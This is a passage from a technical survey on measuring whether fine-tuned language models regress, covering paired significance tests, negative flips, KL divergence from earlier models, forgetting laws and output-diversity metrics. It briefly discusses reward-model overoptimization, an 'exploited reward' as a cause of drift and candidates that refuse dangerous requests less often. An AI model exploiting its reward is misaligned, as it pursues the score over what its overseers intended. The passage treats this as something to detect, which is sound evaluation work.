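Averaging helps so much in a paired comparison because most of the remaining noise comes from variation in the answers. Wang found this on most benchmarks, across more than 100,000 pairs of models. In one example that resembles repeated fine-tuning, two training runs started from the same model and were tested on the same 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive snapshots of each run raised it to 3.5.

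For some uses, the average is the wrong measure. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each try, and another always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model averages 50% and the first 10%. But if a program can check the answers and the model can try many times, the first model will eventually solve every problem, while the second will still solve only half.

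### Negative flips and McNemar's test

A paired comparison of right and wrong answers comes down to counting. Suppose the reference model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the candidate 785:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 760 | 40 |
| Reference model wrong | 25 | 175 |

The 40 questions that the reference model got right and the candidate got wrong are negative flips. The 25 that went the other way are positive flips. In one negative flip that Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, describe, the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and its successor chose the howler monkey. They define the negative flip rate as

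$$\text{NFR} = P(\text{candidate wrong} \mid \text{reference right})$$

which is 40/800, or 5%, in the example. The score fell by only 1.5 points because the positive flips offset most of the loss.

To find out whether the 1.5-point drop could be chance, a developer who has only the totals must combine the standard errors of both scores:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000} + \frac{0.785 \times 0.215}{1000}} = 0.0181$$

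The drop is 0.83 times this standard error of 1.8 points. Equally good models would produce a drop at least that large about 20% of the time (a one-sided p-value of about 0.20), so the comparison does not show a real drop.

The paired calculation gives each question a value of 1 for a negative flip, −1 for a positive flip and 0 if the two models agree. The average of these values is the drop. With $b$ negative and $c$ positive flips among $n$ questions, its standard error is

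$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.065 - 0.000225}{1000}} = 0.0080$$

or 0.8 points, less than half the unpaired figure.

An exact test needs no standard error at all. The 935 questions on which the models agree do not affect the difference between their scores. If the models are equally good, each of the 65 remaining questions is as likely to be a negative flip as a positive one, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of at least 40 heads in 65 tosses:

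$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c} \approx 0.04$$

This is the exact one-sided version of the test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The p-value is just under the usual 5% threshold, so the candidate's drop counts as a regression. If one of the 40 negative flips had been positive, the p-value would have been about 0.07.

The paired test is also much more likely to detect a real drop. If the true drop is 1.5 points and flips remain as common as in the example, the paired test detects it about 59% of the time, compared with about 21% for the unpaired test. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 1,800 questions with the paired test and 9,000 with the unpaired one.

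The exact test is also safer on small benchmarks. The usual error bars assume that scores follow a bell curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against that assumption for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

All of this requires saving the result on every question, which published comparisons often omit. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a Python library of such tests, reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine older models for which only the totals were public. Even with 14,042 questions in the test, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks, each of 0.8 to 1.3 points, could have been chance after a correction for the number of comparisons. A developer who runs both models can save the result on each question and detect smaller differences without running more questions.

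### Detecting very small drops

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, applied the exact test to models compressed to run faster, mostly by storing numbers with fewer bits. They ran Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, a Mistral model and several compressed versions of each on up to six benchmarks, with 25,282 questions in total. They did not study fine-tuning, but the test uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it works the same way for a fine-tuned candidate.

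They first reran the unchanged 8-billion-parameter model with the same command, then with different software, on a single processor and on different hardware. Even at temperature zero, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the questions flipped, because tiny rounding errors can change which token scores highest. The rerun with the same command produced 163 negative and 168 positive flips. The test correctly found no regression in any of these runs.

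Two compressed versions of the same model show why counting flips is not enough. They had almost the same flip rate:

| Version | Negative flips | Positive flips | Share of questions flipped | Drop in score | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations in 8 bits | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | none | 0.60 |
| Attention cache in 8 bits | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |

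Both models had more than 5% flips, and neither scored more than two points lower, so a rule based on either threshold would have treated them the same. Only the balance between the two kinds of flip distinguishes them.

The smallest overall drop that Kübler and colleagues report detecting was 0.29 points, on the 70-billion-parameter model. There were 453 negative flips and 395 positive flips among 20,282 questions, giving a p-value of 0.025. A suite of 1,000 questions would be far less sensitive.

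That result comes from pooling the flips from all benchmarks as if they were one large test. Pooling works well when a change damages every skill a little, but fine-tuning often damages one skill and leaves the rest intact. Suppose one benchmark has 40 negative and 15 positive flips, and five others have 100 of each. The pooled count is 540 negative against 515 positive, which gives a p-value of about 0.2 and hides the obvious loss on the first benchmark.

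Kübler and colleagues therefore propose two further tests. The first, which they call max drop, takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and compares it with the worst result that chance would produce among that many benchmarks. In the example just given, its p-value would be below 0.01. The second is Fisher's method, which calculates a p-value $p_i$ for each of $T$ benchmarks and combines them:

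$$\chi^2 = -2\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i$$

If no benchmark has regressed, Fisher's statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $2T$ degrees of freedom. In simulations, the pooled test was best at detecting losses spread across all tasks, and max drop was best at detecting a loss in a single task. Fisher's method fell between them.

They count a model as degraded if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%. This catches more kinds of damage than a single test would, but it raises the risk of a false alarm, in theory to as much as 15%. One version of the smaller Llama model counted as degraded with an overall drop of only 0.11 points. Most of the evidence came from the science benchmark GPQA, where the model had 17 negative flips and 4 positive ones. This could be a narrow regression or a false alarm, and to find out, the developer would have to rerun the benchmark with fresh samples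 or more questions.

A significance test also can't identify the cause of a drop. The score of one compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 57% to 18%, apparently because of a bug in the software that ran it. A spot check with other software showed a much smaller drop.

To save computing time, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro with slight randomness in its answers and kept only the questions on which its results varied. This cut the test from 12,032 questions to 6,807 while preserving more than 85% of the flips in two compressed models. The method suits compression, which changes a model slightly, but it is riskier for fine-tuning because a round that destroys a skill may also break answers that the reference model always got right.

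### What a small test can resolve

In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,633 examples about Form, a programming language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic expressions. The original model could not write a valid Form program, and the fine-tuned one gave the correct output on 97.7% of 664 tasks. To check for forgetting, Chargeishvili compared the two models on three general benchmarks and concluded that the fine-tuned model had kept its general abilities.

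The table shows the reported drops and the smallest drop that each benchmark could detect with 80% power. The last column uses Wang's rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of a single model's score. Calculating the exact value would require the flip counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Reported drop | Unpaired standard error | Detectable drop, unpaired | Detectable drop, paired |
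|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9,183 | 2.6 points | 0.64 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 200 | 1.5 points | 2.8 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.6 points | 5.3 | 13.2 | 9.4 |

On MMLU, the score fell from 76.5% to 73.9%, a net loss of about 239 questions. Even without pairing the answers by question, the drop is four standard errors (p ≈ 0.00002), so it is almost certainly real. Whether a 2.6-point loss is acceptable depends on the developer's margin.

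HumanEval had the smallest reported drop, from 63.4% to 62.8%, which is one problem. Whenever negative flips outnumber positive ones by one, the exact one-sided p-value is 0.5. The result is compatible with no damage, but also with a true loss several times larger than the one on MMLU, so HumanEval provides the weakest evidence of the reported benchmarks that the model kept its abilities.

Chargeishvili used McNemar's test to compare models on the Form tasks. Running it on the three general benchmarks too would have required only the saved answers.

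### Which flips are luck

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama to judge how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the prompt fixed and counted the judgements that matched a human's under the older version but not under the newer one.

Replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 raised the share of matching judgements from about 23% to between 36% and 41%, depending on the dataset, but 6.7% of judgements went from right to wrong. The published scores imply that this is a share of all judgements, so the newer model got wrong more than a quarter of those that the older one had got right. At the other extreme, the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, released in the summer of 2026, had a regression rate of 2.3%.

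Some of those 2.3% may be noise. When Yu and colleagues repeated their runs with each Gemini Flash version, the totals hardly changed, but flips in opposite directions can cancel out. In an identical rerun by Kübler and colleagues, 331 questions flipped, but the score changed by only about 0.02 points.

Random sampling produces many more such flips. If both models have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, a single answer from each will show a negative flip a quarter of the time, even though their ability is the same. Single answers also miss real changes. If the chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to 60%, a negative flip appears only 36% of the time.

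Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tries to separate the two cases with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has changed by more than the error of a questionnaire. Each model answers every question ten times, and the index divides the change in the share of correct answers by its expected noise:

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}, \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2 + \text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}$$

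SEM is the measurement error of one model's results and equals $\text{SD}\sqrt{1-r}$, where SD is the spread of the model's results across questions and $r$ measures how well one half of the ten answers predicts the other. A question counts as reliably better if the index is above 1.96 and reliably worse if it is below −1.96.

Cacioli applied this to 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The average score rose by 2.8 points between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Qwen 3 did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. It gained in economics, physics and psychology but lost in law.

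For an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli also compared the index with single answers at temperature zero. Of the 425 questions that had changed according to the index, 179 (42%) showed no change in the single answers. Of the 329 flips in the single answers, 83 (25%) were within the noise according to the index. These percentages are approximate because the paper gives two different totals for the changed Llama questions, 426 and 591.

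A weakness of the index is that it uses one noise figure for all questions, although the models answered more than half of them always correctly or always wrongly, with no visible noise. Those questions lower the figure so much that a change of two correct answers in ten counts as reliable. Yet if two models each have a steady 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores out of ten will differ by at least two about half the time. The index therefore flags many chance changes as reliable on the noisiest questions. Cacioli acknowledges that noise differs between questions and suggests a statistical model that allows for it.

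A developer can accept or reject a candidate without judging whether it got worse on each question. Kübler and colleagues average the repeated answers to each question, then run a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' results on each question many thousands of times and counts how often the swapped data show a drop at least as large as the observed one. Averaging the answers keeps the benefit of repeated sampling and avoids the far too small p-value that would result from treating ten answers to one question as ten separate questions.

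### Predicting which answers will flip

All of these methods require questions with known answers. Sheng and Lu tested whether a developer could instead predict negative flips from the models' internal numbers, which would also let the developer send risky requests to the old model. They studied six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They treated the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because it was such a large improvement.

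They tested two kinds of signal. Some come from a single model, such as its confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much less probability one version gives to the other's answer. To score each signal, they calculated how often it ranks a question that flipped as riskier than one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Confidence takes little computation, so it was the baseline that the other signals had to improve on.

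No signal was best on every benchmark. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence worked best, with scores between 0.82 and 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. On the harder mathematics benchmark, signals that compare the versions improved prediction for three of the five main updates. They also helped most often on programming, but HumanEval had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update, too few for firm conclusions. Combining several comparison signals rarely beat the best single signal.

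The old model's uncertainty did not consistently explain the flips either. On MMLU-Pro, the flips were concentrated among questions the old model was unsure about, with scores between 0.74 and 0.84 for the five main updates. On HumanEval, the same measure ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, close to guessing.

Those results cover only questions that the old model had answered correctly, which a developer cannot know for live requests. When Sheng and Lu included all questions, the score for the new model's confidence as a signal fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 on MMLU-Pro, probably because low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong. Some comparison signals declined less, and one fell only from 0.80 to 0.76 on HumanEval. These signals may help a developer decide which answers to inspect first, but they are too unreliable to replace a retention suite whose answers are known.

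## How far the model has moved: KL divergence from an earlier model

Besides comparing test scores, developers can compare two models' output distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This requires prompts but no correct answers, so it can detect changes that no benchmark covers. However, it measures only how much the outputs have changed, and researchers disagree about how well that predicts damage.

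### The definition and its two directions

For two next-token distributions $p$ and $q$, the KL divergence is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose the reference model solves a kind of problem by algebra half the time and with a diagram half the time, while the candidate uses algebra 99% of the time. The forward KL puts the reference model first:

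$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.01} = 1.61$$

The reverse KL puts the candidate first:

$$0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.5} = 0.64$$

Forward KL weights each outcome by the reference model's probability, so it grows large when the candidate stops doing something that the reference model often did. Reverse KL grows large when the candidate often does something that the reference model almost never did. If the candidate never drew a diagram, forward KL would be infinite, but reverse KL would be only 0.69.

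The same definition applies to whole answers, with the sum running over every possible answer. Because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, the KL divergence of whole answers is a sum over tokens. With $\pi$ for the candidate and $\pi_0$ for the reference model, the reverse KL on a prompt $x$ is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

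If the next-token distributions differ by 0.01 nats on average and every answer has 200 tokens, the whole answers differ by 2 nats.

### Estimating it from samples

The sum can't be computed exactly because it covers infinitely many possible answers. The usual solution is to sample answers from the first distribution and average the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probabilities under the first and second distributions (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*).

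In the example above, a developer estimating forward KL would sample from the reference model. An algebra answer contributes $\ln(0.5/0.99) = -0.68$ and a diagram contributes $\ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.91$. These average to the true KL of 1.61, but a single sample gives a negative estimate half the time, even though KL divergence is never negative.

John Schulman proposed a widely used estimator that avoids negative values. With $r = q(y)/p(y)$, each sample contributes

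$$r - 1 - \ln r$$

The added term $r - 1$ averages to zero, so it does not change the expected result. An algebra answer now contributes 0.30 and a diagram 2.93, which again average to 1.61. However, $r$ can become enormous when the sampled answer is very improbable under $p$ but ordinary under $q$.

Amini and colleagues saw this happen with a GPT-2 model that they had trained to write positive film reviews. Its KL divergence from the original model was 6.76 nats. With one sampled answer for each of 512 prompts, the plain estimator had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats. Schulman's estimator had a standard deviation of 2.54 nats and averaged 6.28 nats, which they attribute to numerical instability. The problem came from occasional negative reviews, which the original model was far more likely to write than the trained model.

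Their own estimator still samples answers, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions. This lowered the standard deviation to 0.11. The estimate is never negative, and its variance is never higher than the plain estimator's. The method requires both models' full next-token probabilities, which developers have for their own models.

Sheng and Lu saved computation by using only the 50 most probable tokens at each position, which together held more than 99.9% of the probability on average. Any such comparison requires both models to split text into tokens the same way.

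### What must stay fixed between measurements

A KL value depends on the prompts used to measure it. Suppose a round of legal training shifts a model by 0.10 nats per token on legal prompts and 0.01 on all others. A prompt set that is half legal gives an average of 0.055, while one that is a tenth legal gives 0.019. The same candidate could pass or fail a limit of 0.03 depending on the mix.

The KL divergence of a whole answer also grows with the answer's length. If two candidates both differ from the reference model by 0.02 nats per token, but one writes 100 tokens per answer and the other 400, their whole-answer values are 2 and 8 nats. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect but dilutes changes that happen in one place. If a candidate opens with "Sure" 99% of the time where the reference model opened with "Yes" 99% of the time, that first token contributes about 4.5 nats,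 which is only 0.01 nats per token when averaged over a 450-token answer.

Per-token KL can also be averaged in two ways. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens and a total KL of 1 nat, and another has 990 tokens and a total of 9.9 nats. Dividing the combined KL by the combined number of tokens gives 0.011 nats per token. Averaging within each answer first, then across the two answers, gives 0.055, about five times as much.

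Finally, developers have to keep the direction, the sampling temperature and the estimator the same. In forward KL the reference model writes the answers, and in reverse KL the candidate does. Sheng and Lu instead had each model write one answer per prompt by choosing the most likely token at each step, then scored that fixed text with both models. This gives repeatable numbers, but they describe only one answer per prompt and cannot replace an average over sampled answers.

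### A penalty during training and a gauge afterwards

In reinforcement learning, KL divergence often appears in the training objective itself. The model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 point and $\beta$ is 0.05, a whole-answer KL of 4 nats costs 0.2 points.

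Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the exploitation of reward models that this penalty is meant to limit. They trained models against one reward model and judged the results with a larger one that stood in for human opinion. They used KL divergence from the starting model to measure how much the training had optimized each model. As the divergence grew, the larger reward model's scores rose and then fell, while the scores used in training kept improving.

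A KL penalty in the training code does not guarantee that the model stays close to the earlier one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of implementing the penalty on Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that were learning mathematics. Adding the plain log ratio to the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the model close. This made training unstable at several penalty strengths. Adding Schulman's estimator to the reward made training collapse. Subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward gave the correct gradient on average and produced models that did better in mathematics and on science questions outside the training. Developers should therefore measure the KL divergence of the finished candidate on fixed prompts, whatever penalty the training used.

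### Does the distance predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed an "empirical forgetting law", which states that the forward KL between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets on other tasks. If this holds generally, a developer could estimate forgetting without testing any old skill.

The evidence comes from the experiments in which models forgot less after reinforcement learning than after SFT. In addition to the three language tasks, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model was trained to pick up a can, then tested on whether it could still open and close drawers. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective explicitly kept the model close to its starting point.

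Testing the law required many more training runs than is practical with large models, so the researchers used a small network. They trained it to classify images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In this second stage, any digit of the same parity as the one shown counted as correct, so both 2 and 8 were correct answers for a picture of a 2. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the clothing images.

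Across about 500 runs per method, forgetting plotted against forward KL followed the same curve for every method. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Reverse KL reached an $R^2$ of 0.93, while measures of change in the weights or internal activations reached at most 0.58.

For the language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71, which means that knowing the KL divergence reduces the typical prediction error by only a little under half. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unexplained variance to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

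To check that distance itself mattered, they calculated ideal training labels for the toy task, which they call an oracle. These labels are always correct but otherwise stay as close as possible to the network's original output. Suppose the network sees a picture of a 2 and gives probability 0.40 to the digit 2, 0.19 to 8, 0.01 to 0 and 0.40 to the odd digits together. The oracle drops the odd digits and keeps the proportions among the even ones, so about two thirds of the labels are 2 and one third are 8. The reverse KL from the original output is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$ nats. Labels that are always 0 would be just as correct, but their reverse KL is $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$ nats.

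SFT on the oracle's labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. So in the toy task, what the network learned to output mattered more than the algorithm. The paper's proposed explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage is that it learns from answers the model already gives and therefore tends to find a nearby solution. The paper does not report the oracle check on language models, and it acknowledges having no explanation for why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old skills.

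### Results that do not fit

Sheng and Lu remark that the value of KL divergence for predicting forgetting "remains debated". The studies on either side measured different things:

| Study | Where it measured KL | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | New task | $R^2$ of 0.96 (toy) and 0.71 (language models) |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 evaluation examples | Correlation of 0.52 |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues | Training domain, per token | Correlations from −0.55 to 0.54 |
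| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | Old tasks | Larger KL but less forgetting after reinforcement learning |

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions and solve Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They compared reinforcement learning with SFT on a stronger model's answers and SFT on the model's own initial answers. Forward KL had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of only 0.27.

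Part of the weakness comes from pooling tasks with very different KL values. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT on Countdown gave a KL of 1,254.7 and an average loss of 24.2 points on other tasks. SFT on knowledge questions gave a KL of 48.4 and a loss of 28.9 points. Reinforcement learning on Countdown gave a KL of 70.6 and no loss, so a limit calibrated on knowledge questions would have rejected that model unnecessarily.

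Within a single task, KL tracks forgetting better, but only up to a point. In their published figures for two models on three tasks, reinforcement learning had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting in all six combinations. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six. KL separated small shifts from large ones but did not reliably rank the large ones by forgetting. A similarly wide gap between methods may account for some of the 0.71 that Shenfeld and colleagues found.

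*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) neither confirms nor refutes the law. In the study, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned new facts from invented news or biomedical documents. All four correlations between KL and forgetting were positive on the news, between 0.22 and 0.54, but three of the four were negative on the biomedical documents. Each correlation is based on only six data points, so it would need to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant.

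It does show that a KL penalty is an unreliable safeguard. Learning the news lowered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on hard mathematics from 37.2% to 23.9% without the penalty, but only to 36.2% with it. The penalty helped the 7-billion-parameter model much less, as its score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% without the penalty and to 27.6% with it.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report what looks like a direct contradiction. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. The version trained with reinforcement learning moved further from the original than the SFT version but forgot less. It also kept more of the original's circuit, the set of attention heads that carry out the task, with an overlap of about 68%, against 52% after SFT.

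However, they measured KL on the old tasks, so their result does not test a law about KL on the new task. Their reinforcement learning also started from the SFT model, so they compared one stage of training with two. They studied a single model and published no KL values.

The choice of prompts matters to this dispute because KL is much more tightly linked to forgetting when it is measured on old tasks. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if a model has fully learned an old task, any later increase in its loss on that task equals the forward KL there. This follows from the definition of KL, because the old model's predictions match the correct distribution. On the new task, the link is an observed pattern. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that keeping the model close to its earlier version on the new task can prevent forgetting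 only if the new data resemble the old.

Even on old tasks, a large KL only permits a large loss of accuracy and does not force one. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits how far a score between 0 and 1 can fall:

$$\text{drop} \leq \sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$$

A model may change its wording a lot while answering just as correctly, which would explain how the candidate in the circuit study moved further but forgot less. The inequality also means that a realistic KL limit offers little protection. To guarantee a drop of at most 5 points, the KL of whole answers on old-task prompts must stay below 0.005 nats, and the film-review model had moved by 6.76 nats.

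So the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, but they weaken the claim that one number determines forgetting. A later paper, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), treats the law as an assumption and applies it only to models that succeed equally often on the new task.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) questions the explanation behind the law, that learning from their own answers protects models from forgetting. Its experiments trained models to imitate a teacher model, and learning from their own answers gave no consistent protection. Forgetting depended largely on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and a low rate prevented most of it without reducing accuracy on the new task. These results are still compatible with a link between distance and forgetting, since smaller updates usually leave a model closer to where it started.

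### Which earlier model to measure from

In repeated fine-tuning, a developer can measure KL from the previous round, the best round so far or the base model. Small shifts accumulate over rounds, as small losses in a benchmark score do, but the KL from the starting model can grow much faster than the sum of the KLs between consecutive rounds.

A bell curve makes the arithmetic simple. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$,

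$$\text{KL} = \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{2}$$

If each round shifts the mean by 0.1 in the same direction, each model has a KL of 0.005 from the one before, so a limit of 0.01 per round would never raise an alarm. After ten rounds the mean has moved by 1, and the KL from the starting model is 0.5. The ten per-round values add up to only 0.05 because KL grows with the square of the distance.

If each shift went up or down at random instead, the expected KL from the start after ten rounds would be 0.05, equal to the sum of the steps. Comparing the KL from the start with the sum of the steps therefore helps to distinguish steady drift from random variation. Language models are more complicated than a bell curve, but for small changes their KL behaves roughly this way.

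Measuring KL only from the base model can also miss a recent change. Suppose the eleventh round moves the model by 0.1 in a new direction. The KL from the base model rises only from 0.5 to 0.505, a change that sampling noise can easily hide. The KL from the previous round is 0.005, compared with an expected value of zero if the model had not changed. Developers can measure both distances and keep the distant reference model fixed.

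### What a KL limit can and cannot catch

A KL limit works best when it is based on the developer's own earlier rounds. If ten accepted rounds each moved the model by 0.010 to 0.014 nats per token on a fixed prompt set and the next moves it by 0.06, something unusual has happened. The cause may be a faulty batch of data, a learning rate that was too high or an exploited reward, and the limit flags the change even if no benchmark covers the damage. KL can also warn of changes in conduct as well as skills. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models trained to be safe lost both safety and helpfulness as later training on school mathematics moved them further from their starting point. Larger models lost less, so a limit that suits one model may not suit another.

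A large KL can also be a false alarm. If the new model opens with "Sure" where the earlier one opened with "Yes", the KL at the first token is large even though the change is harmless. And a round that teaches a model something new has to change its outputs, so a KL limit tight enough to prevent all damage would also prevent learning.

A low value is no proof of safety, because KL is an average and can hide a change that users notice. Suppose the probability of an odd word rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 per token, and all other tokens shrink in proportion. The reverse KL is

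$$0.001 \ln \frac{0.001}{0.0001} + 0.999 \ln \frac{0.999}{0.9999} \approx 0.0014$$

nats per token. The forward KL is about 0.0007. Either would disappear among the ordinary differences between rounds in the example above. Yet in answers of 500 tokens, the share that contain the word at least once rises from about 5% to 39%. OpenAI's models developed a habit of this kind with the names of creatures.

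Averaging over prompts hides rare failures in the same way. If a candidate refuses a certain dangerous request 50% of the time and the reference model refuses it 99% of the time, the forward KL is 0.64 nats, counting refusal and compliance as the only two outcomes. If one prompt in a thousand is like this, the average over all prompts rises by only 0.0006 nats.

Developers can recover some of this information by breaking the average down by prompt and by token. Listing the prompts with the largest KL would bring the failed refusals to the top. Adding up each token's contributions could expose the odd word if the calculation covers the full vocabulary. Keeping only the 50 most probable tokens may leave the word out.

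A value above the limit is therefore a good reason to hold a candidate back for wider testing before deciding whether to discard it. The retention suite is still needed when the value is below the limit.

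## How the variety of outputs is measured

A large KL divergence shows that a candidate's outputs have moved away from the reference model's, but not whether they have become less varied. To measure variety, developers sample several answers to each prompt and compare them with one another. The result depends heavily on which features of the answers they compare, and two reasonable measures can move in opposite directions on the same answers.

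### What can vary

Diversity within a prompt is how much a model's answers to that prompt differ, and diversity across prompts is how much its answers to different prompts differ. Suppose a model has one fixed story for each of 100 prompts, and no two stories are alike. Its diversity within each prompt is zero, but its diversity across prompts is high. Another model picks at random from the same ten plots for every prompt. Its answers to any one prompt look varied, but someone who asks it for many stories will soon recognise the plots. Developers can measure diversity across prompts by comparing one answer from each prompt.

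Answers can differ in wording, meaning, logical content or solution method. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, collected replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The replies "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" differ in wording but hardly in meaning. "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really" differ in meaning and also contradict each other, which is a difference in logical content. Answers that agree can still use different solution methods, such as algebra or a diagram.

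If a round of fine-tuning taught a model to answer that question with fifty phrasings of "nothing", its answers would all mean the same thing, but their wording might be as varied as before.

### Counting words

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n pools all answers to a prompt and calculates

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

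The answers "the fire went out" and "the fire burned out" together contain eight words, five of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.625. They contain six pairs of adjacent words, five of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.83.

Distinct-n falls as answers get longer, because words repeat. Suppose a program draws words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, each equally likely. In 100 draws it will produce about 95 different words, for a score of 0.95. In 1,000 draws it will produce about 632, for a score of 0.63, although the program has not changed. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of different n-grams, $U$, by the number that $T$ random draws would be expected to produce:

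$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right)}$$

Here $V$ is the number of possible n-grams, and the program would score about 1 at either length. The correction is imperfect because real text repeats words like "the" far more often than random draws do. Its size also depends on the choice of $V$. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sets $V$ to the vocabulary size raised to the power $n$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this gives 2.5 billion possible pairs, and the correction for 10,000 pairs almost disappears. Setting $V$ to 50,000 for every $n$ would instead raise the same score by about 10%, so EAD values from different papers may not be comparable.

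Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in a set of reference texts, with a penalty for texts that are too short. Self-BLEU treats each answer $y_i$ in turn as the text and the other answers as the references:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{BLEU}\big(y_i, \{y_j\}_{j \neq i}\big)$$

$K$ is the number of answers. A high score means low diversity, and identical answers score 1. The score tends to rise with $K$, because each n-gram has more chances to match.

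All these measures count unwanted differences as diversity. For example, shuffling the words of a sentence creates new word pairs and raises distinct-2. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) therefore requires that a reliable measure not give higher scores for shuffled or nonsensical text.

### Comparing meanings

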